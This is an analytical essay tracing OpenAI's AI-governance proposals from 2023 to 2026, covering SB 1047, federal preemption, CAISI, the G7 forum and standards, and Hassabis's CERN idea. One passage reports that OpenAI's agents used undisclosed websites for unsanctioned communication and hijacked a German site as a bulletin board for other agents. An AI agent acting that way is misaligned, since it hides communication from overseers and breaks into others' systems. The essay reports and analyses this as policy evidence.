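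The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill was milder than the licensing Altman had recommended to the Senate, because no state official had to approve the release. Otherwise, it came close to the powers OpenAI had wanted for an international authority.

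| Powers in OpenAI's 2023 post | Nearest provision of SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | The state attorney general could demand the full safety protocol and audit report |
| Require audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Developers tested their own models and kept records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests |
| Restrict deployment | No release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
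| Set security levels | Protection against sophisticated attackers before training began |

OpenAI still opposed the bill. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thinly. He also thought that federal rules would put the United States in a position to lead on global standards.

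This argument is reasonable and consistent with the 2023 post, which assigned the second step to countries. California cannot negotiate a treaty, and its attorney general has no general access to classified intelligence about weapons. An international inspectorate would also find it easier to work with one federal regulator than with fifty state regulators.

But Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A federal law would remove the incentive to move to another state. If audits and safety tests slow a company down, however, they do so no matter who requires them, so the letter's warning about innovation applies as much to OpenAI's own 2023 proposal as to SB 1047.

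Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed state board but objected to California being in charge of them. Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

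The main weakness of OpenAI's position was that no comparable federal law was close to passing. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that the company supported, which would have given the new US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widened access to research computing, and strengthened AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or undergo an audit.

The State Assembly passed SB 1047 a week after the letter, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the compute threshold in OpenAI's post.

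### Voluntary rules and preemption in 2025

The letter did not make clear what binding federal rules, if any, OpenAI wanted. The company answered that question on 13 March 2025 in a submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Christopher Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Companies would keep the Commerce Department informed about risks and new capabilities, and in return they would get threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. His example of a law to override was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

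Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year and feared that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how narrow the American lead was. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to any national law, including federal law. Rules that bound both Chinese and American developers would address it. OpenAI had proposed an authority for that purpose in 2023, but Lehane's section on regulation did not mention such a body.

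The submission is OpenAI's clearest departure from its 2023 position. Lehane wrote in it that the American AI industry was approaching AGI. Altman had told senators two years earlier that he wanted licences for systems on the way to AGI, so by OpenAI's own account the time for licences was near. The 2023 plan also began with voluntary steps, but governments were then to follow with rules of their own. Lehane wanted Congress to set state rules aside and did not ask it for binding ones in their place.

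Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in May. Its chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", according to a machine transcript on Coconote. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz had asked only about government approval, but Hendrix interpreted the answer as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. The question was also loaded, because the EU's AI Act does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model.

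Even on the narrower reading, Altman's answer is hard to reconcile with the licences he proposed to the Senate in 2023, which were a form of prior approval. He could have said that prior approval would be disastrous for ordinary software but right for the most powerful models. Instead, he returned to an earlier question.

At the U.S. Senate hearing recorded in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Altman accepted that there "need to be some guardrails" and asked for clarity about them. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The witnesses from the chip designer AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes, while Altman thought it unnecessary, though possibly helpful. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting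 to a changed political mood. That seems likely, since President Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January, and a company asking for licences would have found little support in Washington.

OpenAI repeated its offer on 27 October 2025 in another submission to the White House, most of it about electricity supply. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, had replaced the AI Safety Institute. Lehane (2025) suggested that federal law should preempt state laws on the safety and security of frontier models for companies that voluntarily worked with CAISI. California had enacted such a law, SB 53, four weeks earlier. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

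Lehane also wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations" by ensuring that the United States was consistently represented in standards bodies. He did not say which regulations he meant. In the 2023 post, OpenAI had called licences and audits burdensome, but only for models below its threshold.

### Leading the Future

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund the campaign for preemption. He and his wife, Anna, gave 25 million dollars in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with support from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored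 the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.

OpenAI says that it does not fund the group and that Brockman's donations are his own. In June 2026, however, thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* referred to "the PACs it supports", meaning OpenAI. That overstates the evidence on who paid, and the donations do not establish a company position. But Brockman, one of the three people who signed the call for an international authority, did spend heavily on a campaign against state regulation, and the group's aim matched what OpenAI asked the White House for in 2025.

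OpenAI and the fund later diverged. The fund had campaigned against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, but by June 2026 OpenAI was recommending the act to Congress as part of the foundation for a federal law.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, is the company's most detailed proposal for national rules, and it is much more demanding than the submissions of 2025. OpenAI asked Congress to build on the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and SB 315, a similar law in Illinois. It called this "reverse federalism", because the states work out common rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Developers of frontier models would have to:

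- assess severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement
- publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents
- have an independent auditor check their compliance every year
- protect unreleased models from theft
- face enforceable consequences if they broke the rules

CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own legal powers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

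OpenAI's blueprint accepted compulsory testing, which the company had not offered in 2025, but left out the power to restrict deployment that it had proposed in 2023. A company told that its model was dangerous could publish a reply and still release the model. This is in some tension with OpenAI's statement in the blueprint that no one lab should decide the pace of AI.

OpenAI's reasons were practical. It wanted to avoid a single gatekeeper and to keep releasing models in small steps, learning from each one. CAISI was also new and would need time to build skills and credibility. A regulator that can block a product but lacks the staff to evaluate it will either approve everything or delay everything.

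The missing veto may also matter less than it seems. thezvi argued that if an evaluation found something alarming enough, the government would act even without a specific legal power, and the major labs would understand what was expected of them. That is plausible in an extreme case, but if a model were worrying without being obviously catastrophic, a company under commercial pressure would still make the final decision.

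The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also criticised the plan, concluding that most of what it would need to work did not yet exist, including definitions of thresholds and organisations to assess developers. Much of the work of creating these would fall to policymakers, not OpenAI. The institute contrasted the blueprint with a plan published eight days later by Anthropic, a rival developer, that would let the government block or reverse a release.

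The trade-off was that the federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks. thezvi, who thought the document was better than expected, worried most about this part. He feared that Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises, that the executive branch might not enforce the result, and that states could no longer step in. He thought fines of a million dollars, or perhaps even a billion, would not be enough to make a frontier developer comply.

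OpenAI wanted state rules preempted once the federal framework was in place, but the compulsory evaluations would begin only when CAISI was ready for them. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, state rules could lapse well before the first evaluation. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the evaluations had started.

### The September 2026 call for mandatory rules

OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough for AI-accelerated AI development. He also supported shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and said that OpenAI would put safety first if safety and development conflicted.

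Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The other two deal with chatbots for children and with companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in models' capabilities. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, had warned against "policy creep" in the states and said that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. SB 813 does not quite contradict this, since the assessments would come from private organisations, but he wrote in September that he would have preferred Congress to set the rules for them.

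The endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of Lehane's post, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Reuters also reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year. They had turned one hijacked German site into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to appear responsible. But the incidents were also good evidence that voluntary safeguards were insufficient, and Lehane responded directly to them by asking that developers monitor their models and notify anyone whose systems a model had broken into.

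Lehane's explanation, that the models had changed, is consistent with the threshold in the 2023 post. It explains well why OpenAI now supports bills it had not backed before, but it explains the company's lobbying in 2024 and 2025 less well. SB 1047 would have covered future models as they crossed its threshold, and OpenAI was already writing in March 2025 that AGI was near. Rules have to pass before dangerous models arrive if they are to be ready in time, so by waiting until the danger was visible, OpenAI did what its 2023 post had warned against.

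### Requests for international rules

OpenAI did not use any of these letters, submissions or policy papers to ask the US government to negotiate an international agency with powers of inspection. Federal lobbying disclosures reveal little about what OpenAI may have requested in private, because companies must report how much they spent and which bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not what they asked for.

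In the March 2025 submission, Lehane treated other countries mainly as markets and security risks. He divided them into three tiers, from countries committed to "democratic AI principles" down to China and its allies, which would have no access to American systems. An inspectorate would need the cooperation of those bottom-tier countries. He also wanted American diplomats to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad.

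OpenAI was more open to international oversight in its 2026 documents. In the June blueprint, it suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes could develop shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, and could eventually help governments assess whether others were applying agreed safeguards. This modest form of verification would need no new organisation at first. It would also begin with measurement, a problem OpenAI had left unsolved when it proposed limiting the growth of capability in its 2023 post.

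The company's policy agenda, published the day after the blueprint's date, came closest to the old proposal. OpenAI (2026) said policymakers should "begin considering" several more ambitious ideas, including "international governance bodies" to coordinate on frontier risks, safeguards and security incidents. The agenda gave these bodies no power to inspect or restrict anyone. In July, Lehane preferred a national law followed by a US-led framework, and in September he wanted "compatible" international standards, which separate national regulators could apply without a world body.

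## Altman's proposals for a US-led body, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI asked for little at the international level in its lobbying papers, but Altman and Lehane kept proposing international bodies in speeches, articles and press briefings. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an authority that could inspect laboratories and restrict what they released. By September 2026 it wanted the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards, which each government could adopt or ignore. It had also worked out who might write the standards and what they should measure, which it had not done in 2023.

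### The democratic coalition of 2024

In May 2024, Altman said on the *All-In* podcast that he still wanted an international agency to examine the most powerful AI systems and make sure they underwent reasonable safety tests, because they might soon cause serious harm across borders. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation, which he expected to be out of date within a year. He also warned that even slightly too much regulation would be a mistake.

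Two months later, in a Washington Post article of 25 July, Altman described the future of AI as a contest between a democratic vision and an authoritarian one, and called for a coalition of like-minded countries under American leadership. According to Fortune (2024), he warned that authoritarian states would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. If they succeeded, he said, they could build new cyberweapons and force companies to share user data. He set four tasks: better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms for AI.

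The international body came under the fourth task. Altman now called an IAEA for AI only one possible model and offered two others. One would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and add a fund to help countries pay for computing if they followed democratic rules for AI. The other was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate the internet's system of addresses. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) also covered Altman's passage on these models.

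ICANN is an odd model for controlling a dangerous technology. It manages the master directory that browsers use to find websites, and the companies that run endings such as ".org" need contracts with it. Its power comes from running a system that everyone wants to be part of. It does not judge whether websites are safe or carry out inspections as the IAEA does. Neither ICANN nor a network of safety institutes could have blocked the release of an AI model. Altman returned in 2026 to one idea behind the fund, that countries might follow rules in exchange for access to AI.

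Altman's account of the danger had also changed. The authority proposed in 2023 was meant to guard against superintelligence no matter who built it, but by July 2024 his main concern was that an authoritarian government would build powerful AI first. The two concerns are compatible if a democratic lead gives the United States the leverage to set terms for everyone later, which is roughly what Altman had told the Senate. But a coalition formed to stay ahead of China gives China a reason to race and little reason to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. Altman wrote that setting norms would require talking to China, but he gave it no part in the coalition.

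Some advocates of regulation thought Altman had asked for too little domestically. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) but wanted Congress to act more decisively on safety. Altman himself told Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" and wanted more urgency from state and federal governments. Four weeks later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the most ambitious state bill on frontier models at the time.

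### Delhi, and an offer to China

The idea of an agency largely disappeared from OpenAI's policy papers in 2025. In November the company published *AI progress and recommendations*, which asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and to tell each other about new risks. OpenAI compared this with the development of building codes and fire standards. Cities enforce fire codes by law, however, whereas OpenAI was asking the laboratories to agree voluntarily.

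Altman named the IAEA again on 19 February 2026, at an AI summit in Delhi. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, and that it would have to respond quickly as circumstances changed. The IAEA is not known for acting quickly. Its Board took about six years after the Gulf War to approve the Additional Protocol, which was a response to what inspectors had missed in Iraq.

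Lehane was more specific about membership on 13 May, when he briefed reporters in Washington hours before President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. He supported a global governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. He argued that the United States could use its lead in the technology to make AI systems safer everywhere.

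Altman himself was more tentative about China than the headline. Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted him saying that countries around the world, including China, could "potentially participate". Even so, this was a large change from March 2025, when he wanted to deny China American systems altogether. The two positions are compatible. Throughout the cold war, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, while Americans and Soviets sat together on the IAEA's Board.

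The United States and its partners launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 without China, which created a practical difficulty for Lehane's design. A body that grew out of that network would begin with methods and working habits that China had no part in choosing. It would also begin with the United States in the lead, a position that the IAEA's Statute gives to no country.

### A power to slow development

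In June OpenAI revived a stronger idea, an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan dated 8 June, that the company had long believed such a body should ultimately exist. One purpose would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up.

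Altman and Pachocki gave a reason that the 2024 article lacked, which is that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. If two developers both think six months of extra safety work would be wise but only one stops, that developer loses six months of its lead and the world is hardly safer, because the other's model arrives on schedule. Each might stop if it could be sure the other would too. An organisation that both trusted could give them that assurance, but only if it could tell whether a developer had stopped, which would again require inspection or the tracking of computers. Altman and Pachocki did not explain how this would be done.

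They expected that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's staff might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They argued that safety also required this automation, because alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is hard enough that researchers will need AI to help solve it. That argument is serious, but the plan sets a target date for automating research without setting one for the organisation that might need to slow it down.

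The plan is also hard to reconcile with the blueprint for Congress that OpenAI had issued six days earlier, under which CAISI could not block a release. Perhaps Altman and Pachocki meant a body that would arrange slowdowns developers agreed to, which would not need the power to forbid anything. But a developer that refused could then keep going, and the others would be back in the race they were trying to leave.

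### Washington restricts the models

While OpenAI was describing future institutions, the US government began restricting models. In early June Trump signed an executive order setting up a testing programme for frontier models that the administration called voluntary. The following week the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to OpenAI's rival Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of security concerns, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. It restored Fable 5 around the start of July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

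OpenAI faced the same policy with its next model, GPT-5.6, and agreed to release it first to partners that the government had approved. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*, drawing on a report in The Information, described officials as "approving access customer by customer" during this phase. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with US officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

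*What Should Be Done*, in Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of former Trump White House AI adviser Dean Ball, called the result a licensing regime in all but name. Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew which safety standards a company had to meet to get permission, including, as far as he could tell, the administration itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the Anthropic episode a "debacle" and a setback to stable AI governance in the United States.

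With these restrictions, Washington had just used the strongest power in the 2023 post, the power to restrict deployment, without an international authority or a published standard. Foreign governments found that their companies and agencies could lose access to an American model within days. OpenAI also had reason to want a change, because it would have trouble selling its models abroad if it could not predict who would be allowed to buy them. Agreed standards might make access decisions more predictable for both OpenAI and foreign governments, and access became a central part of OpenAI's proposals over the next three weeks.

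### The lunch at Evian

G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch on 17 June 2026 at Evian-les-Bains in the French Alps. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Altman sat between Trump and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, and was the first executive to speak. Hassabis also attended, as did Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic.

"Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told the G7 leaders, according to excerpts released by OpenAI and quoted in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes him as adding that "no single lab should be making the decisions". He asked for an international forum. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported from OpenAI's briefing that the forum would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide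 impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and be "a venue for cooperation among nations".

Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and companies in the room had been moving toward agreement on the idea. He described the forum as a place for "different democratic countries" to work out standards, which he hoped would help secure continued access to frontier models. Five weeks earlier, he had spoken of including China. The lunch was private and Lehane was promoting his own company's proposal, so his account is weak evidence of how far the governments agreed. The governments did care about access. Leicester and Chan reported in *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* that the host, President Emmanuel Macron, asked the Americans to share their most advanced AI and urged the wealthy democracies to work together to regulate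 it.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to the OpenAI official who briefed Semafor. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It monitors risks to the global financial system and coordinates the national authorities that regulate banks and markets. It has no legal power over those authorities, though its members agree to let one another review how they apply its standards.

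The Financial Stability Board, Carney's comparison, is closer than the IAEA to what Altman described at Evian, because it works through national regulators and does not inspect companies. But its members include China and Russia. The G20 included them because a banking crisis in a large economy can spread whether or not the country is democratic. A dangerous AI model could spread in the same way, which is a good argument against Lehane's narrower membership.

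### Access for those who follow the rules

Altman described the forum again in the Financial Times on 1 July. In the passages that SiliconANGLE quotes, the first two functions are nearly the same as at Evian, but the third has changed from offering a venue for cooperation to making the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman now also said the forum would be "US-led". He wrote that it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely. As precedents he cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA.

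Conditional access makes this the first of Altman's international proposals to contain something like a sanction. It resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspections in return for civilian technology. Aviation works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency cannot ground aircraft, but the American regulator checks whether other countries' authorities meet the agency's standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. Most governments tolerate the checks because their airlines want to land there. An AI forum that controlled access to the best models could have comparable influence without needing a Security Council vote.

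The incentive works on countries that want American models and cannot build their own. It is weaker for China, which has capable developers and has spent years preparing to do without American technology. It also puts little pressure on the laboratories the forum is supposed to govern, since OpenAI would lose nothing if the forum cut it off from its own models. To discipline a developer, the forum would have to stop others from buying that developer's products or deny it chips, and Altman's quoted proposal includes neither measure.

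The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users, so a country that followed the rules would also want to know whether membership protected its access from another such order. That protection would require the United States to give up part of its control over exports to an international forum, but membership would be worth much less without it. Altman's call for American leadership suggests that Washington would make the final decision on access.

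SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, for a different reason. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. A forum that rewards countries and companies for following the rules has to check whether they do. In 2023, OpenAI had at least suggested tracking compute and energy use.

### Standards without licences

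By September 2026, several heads of AI companies had called for a coordinated slowdown, and Xi was due at the White House. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if*, reported on 12 September that Altman thought a US-China deal on AI would earn both presidents the prize. He said that even an agreement between the two countries on "some shared standards and testing" would be a wonderful accomplishment. Such an agreement would be much more modest than a world agency, and China would be central to it.

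On 21 September, three days before Xi's visit, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement. It wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. It warned that careless work toward it could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood.

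Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quoted the proposal's statement that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". This is the clearest difference from the 2023 proposal. Each national government would decide whether and how to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI again pointed to aviation and finance, this time as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

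The work would go through CAISI, national industry bodies, and AI safety institutes in ten countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. OpenAI wanted them to consult outside experts and developers of open and closed models, and to avoid favouring any company, country or business model. It suggested standards in three areas.

First, developers and governments would need common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including the share of a company's research that AI systems carry out on their own. The yearly limit in the 2023 post lacked a unit, and these measures would partly supply one. A company might report, for example, the share of its experiments that AI systems designed and ran without a person's approval. Developers could dispute what counts as an experiment, but outsiders could at least compare one year with the next.

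OpenAI's next area is human oversight, particularly which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. The last area is a shared way to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi that this should cover incidents both in pre-release testing and in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

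Incident reporting may be the most immediately useful of these ideas. The weekend before, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, mentioned a possible hotline. A promise to report serious incidents means little unless both sides agree on what is serious, which a common scale would help them do. Nuclear safety has precedents for both notification and a scale. A few months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and in 1990 the IAEA introduced a seven-level scale for rating them. Both are still in use, though neither gave the IAEA any power over reactors.

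China's place in the September proposal is unclear. OpenAI did not exclude China, and standards that favour no country should in principle suit it. But the national institutes OpenAI named did not include China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has existed since 2025. In *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would be happy to trust the United States to define global standards. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) give some reason for doubt in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, where they found that China wanted to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Two days after OpenAI published its proposal, Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

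### What OpenAI dropped and what it added

The proposals of 2023, July 2026 and September 2026 differ on nearly all six questions. The July column is based on the passages of Altman's article that SiliconANGLE reported.

| Question | May 2023 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Efforts above a threshold of capability or compute | Advanced AI and the laboratories that build it | Frontier models, identified by capability benchmarks, and automated AI research |
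| Who joins? | An "international" authority, members unspecified | Countries and companies that follow the rules, under US leadership | The United States, working with AI safety institutes in ten named countries |
| What powers? | Inspect, audit, test, limit deployment, set security levels | Set standards, analyse risks, make the technology available | Write technical standards that governments may adopt |
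| How does it check compliance? | Inspection, with tracking of compute and energy | No method given | Common measurements and incident reports; any legal checks are national |
| What happens to violators? | Nothing specified | Loss of access, by implication | Whatever national law provides |
| First steps and dates? | Voluntary steps by companies, then national rules; no dates | The United States takes the lead; no dates | Begin with CAISI and the existing institutes |

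By July, Altman's proposal no longer included powers to inspect laboratories, order audits, limit deployment or set security levels. It still covered testing, but as a subject for standards rather than something an authority would do to a company. Its one means of pressure was conditional access, which September's description of the standards omitted.

The proposals were less consistent about the power to slow development. The yearly limit proposed in 2023 was followed by a proposal for a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, and on 9 September Lehane still wanted compatible international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Twelve days later, none of OpenAI's three areas for standards included a rule about slowing down. OpenAI may have seen measurements of self-improvement as preparation for such a rule, since they could inform one. But a government could adopt all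 three sets of standards without any agreement on when development must stop.

But the later proposals are easier to start. In September OpenAI named a government body that could begin the work, named existing partners, and listed things for them to measure. Officials could put that list on the agenda of a meeting the following month, which they could not have done with an "IAEA for superintelligence".

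China's role in the proposals changed more often than the proposed body's powers did, and it tended to change with the audience. Lehane spoke of Chinese participation on the eve of a Trump-Xi meeting, and of democratic countries after a lunch with the G7. Altman praised the idea of a US-China agreement shortly before Xi came to Washington. Fitting a proposal to what governments might accept that week need not be cynical, but it does mean that OpenAI never settled whether its body was an alliance of democracies or an arrangement between rivals. An alliance of democracies can agree quickly but leaves out the second-largest AI power, while an arrangement that includes China would have to deal with distrust from the beginning and so needs much stronger verification.

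### Whether standards need enforcement

On the day Altman's article appeared, the Washington think tank Brookings responded to the executives' Evian proposal with *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). It advised the G7 to accept the offer, but to include governments and civil society in writing the standards and to make the result binding. Otherwise, it argued, "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

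Brookings thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid following different rules in different countries, which it considered a legitimate business concern. But if the standards covered only technical questions, the companies would get their uniform market while governments would merely appear to be acting. Brookings therefore also wanted standards for how companies behave, including audits of their conduct and fair access to computing power for other developers. This would take the body well beyond the catastrophic risks that concerned OpenAI and make it harder for governments to agree. The argument about enforcement does not depend on these broader standards.

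Brookings took two precedents from finance, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee. The G7 set up the Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It has no police force, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with them. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, though central bankers founded it in 1974. The Committee cannot compel banks to follow its standards, but national regulators turn them into binding rules.

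OpenAI's case for starting with standards is stronger than Brookings's phrase about suggestions implies. Standards don't require a treaty, so work can start at once with institutes that already employ people who test models. Governments that would never let a foreign body veto an American or Chinese product might still agree on how to measure one. In June, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described national institutions sharing methods and evidence, a first step towards the mutual checks in the company's blueprint. This order makes technical sense, because inspectors need something to measure before they can apply a limit.

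OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* also argued that US leadership on international standards required a strong national foundation, which meant "getting our own house in order". Combined with OpenAI's September request for mandatory federal rules, this suggests something like the Basel arrangement. Experts from several countries would write the standard, and Congress would make it a law that binds OpenAI. On that reading, standards can become enforceable even if they are not licences.

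However, governments adopt the Basel standards late or only in part when their own industry objects. In 2023 American regulators proposed strict rules to carry out the last part of Basel III, but they retreated the next year after heavy lobbying by banks. AI standards would face the same pressure, and probably more of it, because a country that left out the burdensome parts might gain a lead in a technology that its rivals regard as decisive. OpenAI's September proposal leaves that choice to each government, with no penalty for leaving parts out. Altman had suggested a penalty in July, when he made access to the technology conditional on following the rules.

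## Hassabis's idea of a CERN for AGI

Most of Altman's proposals would leave rival companies building AI separately, while an outside body inspected them or wrote their standards. Demis Hassabis has wanted the rivals to do the last part of the work together. He has talked about a CERN for AI since at least 2023, mostly in interviews and on conference stages, and has used the phrase for two different institutions: one that would study how to make AI safe while companies went on building it, and one that would build AGI itself.

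### The 2023 version

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In October 2023, a week before governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, he told the Guardian that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis (Milmo, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, 2023).

Hassabis named three bodies in order. He said the world should "start with something like the IPCC", a research agreement that produces reports. Eventually he wanted "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", which would do research internationally. He was most tentative about the last body, the IAEA. According to the text on cur.at, he thought "maybe" there would "one day" be an equivalent that audits AI systems.

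Hassabis began with research, which makes technical sense because an inspectorate's safety tests would depend on research that nobody had done. OpenAI's proposal five months earlier had begun with the inspectorate. The drawback of Hassabis's order is that nobody would check on any developer until the last of the three bodies existed, and he gave no dates. Governments did take something like his first step after Bletchley, when they commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which was published in full in January 2025.

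### From safety research to the last steps

In August 2024, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast that he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. He now meant a laboratory that would build AGI, whereas the one he had described to the Guardian would only have studied safety.

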